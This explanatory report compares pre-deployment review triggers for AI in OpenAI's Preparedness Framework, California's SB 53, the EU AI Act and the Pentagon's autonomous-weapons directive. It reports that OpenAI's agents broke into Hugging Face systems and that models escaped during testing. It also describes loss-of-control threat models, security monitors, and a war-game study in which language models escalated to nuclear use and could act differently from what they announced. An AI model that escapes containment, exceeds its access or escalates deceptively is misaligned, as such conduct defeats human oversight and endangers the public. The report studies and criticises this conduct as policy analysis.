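# Stakes-based triggers for reviewing AI before deployment: military use, biological risk and synthetic manipulation

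## What makes a domain high-stakes, and how a trigger works

A stakes-based trigger is a rule set in advance that requires someone to review an AI system, and if necessary hold it back, because of how much harm the system could do in a given domain. Governments, armed forces and AI companies have all written such rules. The rules cover weapons that select their own targets, models that could help a person build a biological weapon, and software that imitates people or tries to influence their beliefs. The review usually comes before deployment, meaning before a developer releases or sells the system or a customer uses it, because until then a single organisation can still stop it.

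Close scrutiny is too expensive to give to every piece of software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, which outsiders already check routinely. It calls for independent audits of all the leading developers, with particularly strong audit requirements where a government buys systems for domains such as health and defence. A trigger sets the level of scrutiny by a rule written before anyone has a particular product to defend.

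### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger has five parts: the harm it is meant to prevent, the threshold at which the rule applies, a judge who decides whether a system has crossed that threshold, the action that must follow, and the exemptions. The judge is needed to settle disagreements about whether a system has crossed the threshold, and the required action ensures that the judge can do more than express concern.

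OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a short example. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring for misuse, limits on access and protection against theft. One of its rules covers AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI fears that new capabilities could arrive faster than its oversight practices can handle, to the point where people could lose control of the system. This kind of account of who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps, is called a threat model.

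A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the "Critical" threshold when it can carry out AI research entirely by itself. The observable sign OpenAI names for this is that the company makes a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

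The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management then accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise if the group asks them to, but they have no vote. At the High level, OpenAI must tighten security. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

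Under an exemption for marginal risk, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restraint adds little safety once the same capability is available elsewhere. But this creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI benefits from relaxing the requirements and also decides whether the conditions hold.

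A trigger's exemptions can matter more than its threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, covers catastrophic risks. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), legislators excluded risks from publicly accessible information, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The definition therefore leaves out risks from lawful use by the US armed forces, however many people that use might endanger.

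### What can set a trigger off

A use trigger depends on what people do with a system. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of an army that might use a model to scan and transliterate archival documents or in an active targeting system. Only the targeting system belongs in a high-stakes category, although the institution is the same. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, with a list of uses that attract extra duties. Use triggers suit situations where an identifiable customer has a declared purpose. They are much less effective against deliberate misuse, since a person who wants a pathogen will not declare that purpose.

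A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of what anyone says they want it for. Developers test the model before release, and a result above the threshold triggers the rule. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which triggered stronger safeguards. The weak point is the testing. OpenAI itself treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

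A proxy threshold uses a stand-in for risk that can be counted, which is easier than testing the model. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, the count includes later fine-tuning. A developer can work out that number without knowing anything about what the model has learned, so it is only a rough guide to risk. The threshold would miss a small model trained on dangerous material and include a large harmless one.

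Finally, an incident can set off a review. After OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company said it slowed down because of both the incident and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. The response looks improvised, because in the 2025 framework OpenAI had promised only to review its safeguards if it found evidence that they were failing.

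The episode led to a clearer incident trigger, which has all the essential parts, including a deadline and a default response. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over certain training, testing and internal use of its strongest models. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

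Rule-makers often combine these types of trigger. California used the number of operations to decide which models the law covers and an amount of harm to decide which risks their developers must assess. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic audits, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

### The criteria for high stakes

Five considerations for deciding which domains deserve a trigger recur in the literature, under varying names. Two concern the size of the harm: how badly it affects each person and how many people it affects. The other three concern what people can do once the harm has begun: whether they can reverse it, whether it moves faster than they can intervene, and whether later defences exist, such as vaccines, software patches, or a bank that can cancel a payment.

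Speed, irreversibility and a lack of later defences are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. A blackout can spread across a power grid in minutes, faster than operators can follow, but engineers can still restore the supply afterwards. An engineered pathogen might take weeks to spread, slowly enough to watch, but nobody can recall it. In its threat model for novel biological agents, OpenAI notes that society would have few safeguards available.

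Stix and colleagues offer the most explicit definition. They call a deployment context (the combination of a use and a setting) "high-stakes" if people can reasonably expect a malfunction there to have severe effects, and if the setting has features, such as high complexity and little time to respond, that make a malfunction likely to set off a chain of further failures before anyone can stop it. A malfunction need not be more likely in such a context than elsewhere, but the expected damage is greater.

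They focus on loss of control, roughly a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. They start from the setting in which a model will be used because researchers disagree about which capabilities would let it escape control, and at what level. Decision-makers will wait a long time for that agreement, but anyone can already find out that a model is about to be deployed in a power station.

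To find out which settings qualify, the team read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and applied three criteria. First, a passage had to describe, in some causal detail, how an AI system could bring about an outcome. Second, the outcome had to count as loss of control under at least one of four published definitions, and 40 scenarios met that test. Third, the description had to be concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage, which left 12 scenarios. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four were one each of war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

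Stix and colleagues identified two high-stakes settings from this material, critical national infrastructure and the military. They added a third, AI research and development, based on other literature about AI that accelerates its own progress. They advise anyone deploying AI to first establish whether the setting is high-stakes, then look for ways one failure could cause others, and give the system only the access and authority its task needs.

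The list is sensible, but the evidence behind it is thinner than the figure of 130 works might suggest. The infrastructure and military entries are each supported by two imagined scenarios, and three of those four come from a single 2025 publication by Kalra and Boudreaux. The team also meant to measure severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) separately, but used the same economic estimate for both because the scenarios contained too little information about persistence. The exercise therefore doesn't measure irreversibility independently. There is better support elsewhere. US law, for instance, has long treated infrastructure as critical if its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health.

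Pandemics and manipulation are among the 12 scenarios but not on the list of settings, because they are outcomes that a model can contribute to from an ordinary chat window. This partly explains why developers have mostly used capability thresholds for biological risk, while rules for the military tend to start from how AI is used.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI approached the same question from the side of the model. It gives full monitoring, with thresholds and mandatory safeguards, only to a capability whose risk passes five tests:

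1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* A plausible threat model leads to harm above a stated size.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of, say, 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

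A risk must meet all five criteria to be on OpenAI's main list. In 2025 three areas did: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons are clearly severe risks, but OpenAI observed that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it moved the area to a secondary list of "research categories". It promises to study the area further and, if a model shows the ability, to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

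Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to this basic design because the policy covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and knows how to measure. He is especially critical of the fifth test, which he traces to Meta, and he worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with risks until it is too late. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed the criteria.

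The measurability test still has some merit, because a threshold that no one can test for will never trigger a review, and listing it would give false comfort. The fifth test is harder to defend as a condition of entry. It is based on the idea that society can correct slow and repairable harms as they appear, which is true only if somebody notices them and has the power to act. A harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations could fail the test for years.

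### Where the severity line sits

"Severe" harm has to be defined with a number, and the published numbers differ widely. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a stated size, as quoted in a California Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI defines "severe harm" in a footnote. Stix and colleagues use a third benchmark, from the Strategic National Risk Assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to decide which events count as national.

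| Source of the line | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| US national risk assessment, 2011 (money thresholds only) | – | Over $100 million for hazards such as floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure; $1 billion or more for cyberattacks on data |

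If "thousands" means at least two thousand and "hundreds of billions" at least two hundred billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people harmed and 200 times California's for financial damage. The least costly of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios, at about $30 billion, would far exceed California's threshold but, judged by money alone, fall short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures address lesser harms.

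The California figures apply only to deaths or damage from a single incident in which the model did one of several listed things (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to Goodwin's summary, these include helping to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year would probably meet none of these conditions, even though 200 deaths is four times the stated figure.

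The figure of 50 is also arbitrary. An earlier version of the bill, described in another California Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators later halved that number but kept the billion-dollar threshold. OpenAI's threshold helps determine which capabilities can halt a release or a training run, while California's defines what large developers must assess and report. This includes giving the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

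### When a review is worth its cost

Why should irreversibility weigh so heavily in these lists? A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that a review catches the flaw, *L* the loss if the flaw does its full damage, and *r* the share of that damage which people could still avert after release, for example by withdrawing the product. Without a review the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L. A review removes the fraction *d* of it, at a cost *C* that includes the delay. So review before release pays when

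p × d × (1 − r) × L > C.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw that could cause a $10 billion loss, and a $2 million review would catch half of such flaws. If none of the damage can be undone after release (r = 0), the review saves an expected $5 million and is worth doing. If people can avert 90% of the damage after release, the expected saving falls to $0.5 million, a quarter of the review's cost, even though the possible disaster is the same size. With these figures, the review breaks even at r = 60%.

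The form of release also matters for this reason. A company that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, which keeps *r* above zero, but it cannot recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them. OpenAI therefore lists the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment of a model it has already cleared.

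The formula also implies a problem with letting developers judge whether a review is worthwhile. A developer bears most of *C*, through lost sales and idle researchers, while people outside the company bear most of *L*. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore skip reviews that would benefit society as a whole. Brundage and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion when they warn against companies "checking their own homework".

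The more serious problem is estimating *p*. An insurer can look up how often a common fault occurs, but there is often no record of the harms that triggers are meant to prevent. OpenAI's "net new" test almost guarantees this, since it selects outcomes that nobody could have produced before. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". If well-informed people put *p* anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, with the other figures as before and r = 0, the value of the review ranges from $0.5 million to $50 million, so the formula doesn't resolve their disagreement.

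This calculation breaks down for the most extreme harms. Stix and colleagues place human extinction at $550 trillion on their scale of damage. With that figure as *L*, a $2 million review pays for itself if the chance of the flaw is greater than about one in 140 million. No one can tell a probability of that size from one a hundred times smaller, so the outcome depends on who supplies the guess.

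A precautionary rule does not depend on *p*. It sets an unacceptable level of harm and requires action as soon as there is a credible path to that harm that nobody can rule out. Whoever wants to go ahead then has the burden of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it began to apply its strictest security requirements on that basis, weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. Stix and colleagues go further for a few uses, which they would prohibit without a review. They hold that organisations should refuse to give an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

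Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors. Since almost any disaster is conceivable, a rule that demanded proof of safety against every one would stop everything. Tests such as "plausible" and "severe" limit the cases in which the burden of proof shifts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 a year after it passed, calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California responded by requiring developers to disclose what they know about the risks and letting public bodies check it. That should narrow the range of guesses about *p* over time, though it offers little protection against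 a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

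## The EU AI Act: listed uses and large models

The EU AI Act is a product-safety law for artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies to companies that sell AI in the European Union, including foreign ones, and to organisations that use AI there. The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation and, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), AI-generated intimate imagery without consent. It places few requirements on most other software.

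Between those extremes, legislators set two stakes-based triggers. A use trigger covers systems that their makers intend for listed purposes, such as ranking job applicants. A proxy threshold covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, if training them took a very large amount of computation.

### Listed uses and the assessment before sale

*Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition gives two routes by which a system becomes "high-risk". The first applies when the system is a product (or a safety component of one) that existing EU law requires an outside body to examine, as with many medical devices. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Only the uses named within each area count. The list includes credit scoring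 under essential services, for example, but not car insurance pricing. Classification depends on the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) describes in its documentation.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against seven requirements:

- a process for managing risks throughout the system's life
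- suitable training and test data
- technical documentation
- automatic logs
- instructions that let the buyer interpret the output
- effective human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level the provider judges acceptable. It sets no severity threshold of the kind California uses.

The provider carries out the assessment alone in seven of the eight areas, under *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition. It checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. In biometrics, the eighth area, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a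 national authority has approved. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines both the quality system and the documentation, and continues to monitor the quality system afterwards. On the product route, existing product law determines who carries out the assessment.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes a derogation for exceptional cases, under which an authority can let a system onto the market before the assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or protecting lives.

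A company can therefore sell software that marks exams or screens job applicants before anyone outside the company has reviewed it. The argument for this is that authorities can later demand the file and fine the company. That argument is reasonable where people can correct a bad outcome, but much weaker for a safety component in an electricity grid, which the provider may also assess alone.

### The exception in Article 6(3)

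A listed system can still escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must meet one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing human review.
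4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

Systems that profile people, meaning they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone, never qualify for the exception. A tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance therefore stays high-risk, while one that converts their CVs into a common format probably qualifies for the exception.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in a public database, and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out only in May.

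In July 2026, legislators amended the Act to cut costs, which also made the exception less visible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, removed two items from the database entry, including the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but they have to suspect something before they ask, and rejected applicants and journalists can no longer read even the summary.

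### Adding a use to the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the list without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as uses already listed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* reproduces the article.

To judge the risk, the Commission weighs eleven criteria. They include how severe and how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether those people depend on the outcome, and whether the outcome can be reversed. The Commission also considers the system's autonomy, the data it uses, its benefits, and the protection existing law gives. Article 7 assigns no weights or scores, so the Commission must judge how much each criterion matters.

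The table applies the main criteria to a listed use and an unlisted one. The unlisted use is a hypothetical case in which a DNA synthesis company uses software to check orders for genetic material from dangerous pathogens. The entries are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Ranking job applicants (listed) | Clearing DNA orders (not listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost income, discrimination | Possibly mass death, if a dangerous order gets through |
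| Probability | Fairly high: many employers use such tools, and complaints of bias exist | Low or unknown: no disaster to learn from |
| People affected | Every applicant, some groups more than others | Potentially whole populations |
| Dependence on the outcome | High: an applicant can rarely opt out | Total: the public has no say in the order |
| Reversibility | Partial: a recruiter can reconsider, if anyone notices | None once a pathogen spreads |

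The DNA software rates worse on every row except probability, so the Commission could plausibly argue that it meets the risk condition. The Commission still could not add the software to the list, because laboratory security is not among the eight areas. Only the European Parliament and the Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws, can create a new area.

The criteria suit cases in which an organisation uses software to make a decision about an individual, such as when an employer assesses a job applicant. They fit less well when the victims never come into contact with the system. A list of declared uses also cannot cover deliberate misuse of a general chatbot, so the rules for general-purpose models have to address it.

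### General-purpose models above 10^25 operations

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives examples of such risks, including major accidents, weapons development and models that copy themselves. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release.

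The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due well before the model exists.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists seven things to consider:

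- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output, including biological sequences
- test results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach among businesses, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users.

The last two measure how widely people use a model, regardless of its abilities. A fairly ordinary model could qualify because a fault in it would affect thousands of companies at once.

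A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. It submits its arguments with the notification and has the burden of showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the arguments must be based on what the model can do. A company whose large training run produced a mediocre model might succeed. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

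### The Code of Practice

Providers in this class must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

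Signatories must always assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons.
- *Loss of control* over the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

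OpenAI therefore has to assess, for the EU, a kind of risk it dropped from its own main list in the same year.

Before releasing a model, the signatory must analyse each risk, run evaluations, put safeguards in place and compare the remaining risk with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. The signatory must not release the model if that risk is unacceptable. It normally also needs outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, by the day of release or, in some cases, up to 15 working days later.

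The AI Office does not have to approve anything before the model goes on sale, and the developer sets the acceptance criteria. The Code therefore makes the review compulsory for signatories but leaves most of the decision to the developer, as OpenAI's own framework does.

### Whether the list and the threshold can keep up

Critics of this kind of law often object that lists go out of date and that computation is a poor measure of danger. The Act's drafters partly agreed. They called computation only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and included ways to change both the list of uses and the computation trigger.

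The Commission must consider once a year whether the list of uses in Annex III needs changing. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also require outside assessment in the seven areas where providers now assess themselves. The rules for the Article 6(3) exception favour caution, because the Commission may add or change conditions but must delete one if there is reliable evidence that protection requires it.

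These procedures work only inside the eight areas, and nothing comparable exists for a danger outside them. The Commission's first report on whether to add areas is due in August 2028, and legislators would then have to act on it. But they can move fast when they agree. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, and it both added the ban on intimate imagery and relaxed other rules.

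If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027. It would then fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25 with the same abilities. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and Article 51 requires it to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

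Adjusting the threshold is complicated because the preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition pushes the threshold up as the leading models improve, which suits a regulator with limited staff. But the abilities that matter for biological risk are fixed, and a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so after a stronger one appears.

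The objection is therefore stronger against the list than against the threshold. The Commission can override the threshold for a single model on any of seven grounds, but it has no equivalent power over a dangerous use outside the eight listed areas. The override works only if the Commission learns of the model in time.

### What applies now

High-risk systems do not yet need a conformity assessment. The European Union postponed that requirement to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product route, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 7 is also postponed, so on a literal reading the Commission cannot add a use to Annex III before December 2027.

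Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Selling one unit before the duties begin also exempts later units of the same model, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

The rules for large models have moved faster. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, a Commission spokesman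 said the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

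Any such case will have to settle whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and these models escaped during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts think it does not apply for this reason. A Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, replied that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale. But if the experts are right, a company could cause serious damage with an unreleased model before the Act's main duties for that model begin.

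### The exclusion of military and national-security systems

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. A system that also has a civilian or policing use stays within the Act. The exclusion covers only AI systems, so the provider of a general-purpose model sold on the open market still has duties under the Act even if an army buys it.

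The preamble, available in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), justifies this on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. There are also practical reasons. Product-safety law aims to stop products from hurting people, so it is poorly suited to weapons, and few armies would give a civilian inspector the technical file of a targeting system.

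The main argument against exempting military and national security uses is that the stakes are so high. By the Act's own criteria, a system that selects targets would rank above almost everything in Annex III, because the harm is death, which is irreversible, and the person affected cannot opt out. International law requires many states to check whether new weapons are lawful, but each state reviews its own, usually in secret. The national security exemption also covers much more than warfare. For example, an intelligence service could use software to flag residents as suspects without the checks that the police would need for a similar tool.

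The exclusion is easier to defend for weapons than for domestic surveillance. Member states would probably not have accepted EU inspection of their armed forces, and a law requiring it might not have passed. A domestic watchlist raises the same problems of error and redress as the policing uses in Annex III, and secrecy makes it harder for the people affected to discover errors.

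## The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

The EU leaves the review of military AI to the states that use it. The United States has had a public rule for part of that review since 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive sets a use trigger that applies to any weapon that can select its own targets, unless an exemption covers it. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department now also uses the name Department of War, so recent documents refer to a "Secretary of War".

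### What could go wrong

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is mainly meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Unintended engagements happened with older technology during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

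Weapons can also fail in conditions that nobody tested, and enemies create such conditions on purpose with decoys, jamming, false signals and attacks on the supply chain. An image recogniser that identifies tanks well on a test range may do badly once the enemy covers its tanks with branches or paints tank shapes on trucks. Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake, so one trick could work against a whole fleet.

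Over-reliance is a risk even when a person makes the final decision. An officer who has watched a system give a hundred good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely, particularly under time pressure. The human check is then still formally in place, but it catches few errors.

Speed also creates a risk of escalation. If opposing systems respond to each other within seconds, a minor clash could grow before either commander understands how it began. Related experiments examine how language models choose when they play the leaders themselves.

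In a 2026 simulation published as *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a fictional crisis. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games (329 turns in total), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

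These results are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample, and no human players took the same roles for comparison. The models had no population to lose, and they may have treated the exercise as a strategy game in which using every available option is normal. Real leaders also have advisers, allies and officers who can object. But the experiment is evidence against the assumption that a model absorbs the human taboo on nuclear weapons from its training data, which matters if a staff officer asks a model for options.

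Nuclear command is the extreme case because a launch would cause enormous harm and could not be undone. A model could contribute to a disaster without controlling the missiles, by misreading sensor data or by giving a president with minutes to decide an overconfident summary of an ambiguous warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Software in his position would have needed some basis for treating its input as unreliable.

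### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. One particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The software may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses which ones to attack. A sophisticated weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous while a much simpler one is autonomous.

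The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so a commander might satisfy the standard by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. Many people mistakenly believe the policy requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes and corrects an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said so in 2021.

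Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early scientific research, according to Breaking Defense.

### The two approvals

The first approval comes before "formal development", the stage at which a programme moves from maturing its technology to building the weapon. The second comes before the military fields the weapon, making it available for operational use. At each stage, the officials must verify the following.

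| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations of the system, training and doctrine have shown that it works |
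| Limits on the attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, along with monitoring for changed conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
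| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

If a weapon contains AI, the officials also check that it is consistent with the department's AI ethics principles. At the first stage, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

Reviewing a weapon twice makes sense because changing the design is cheapest before the department has spent much money on it, but nobody can know how the finished weapon behaves until it exists. All three officials must agree at each review, so any one of them can block a weapon.

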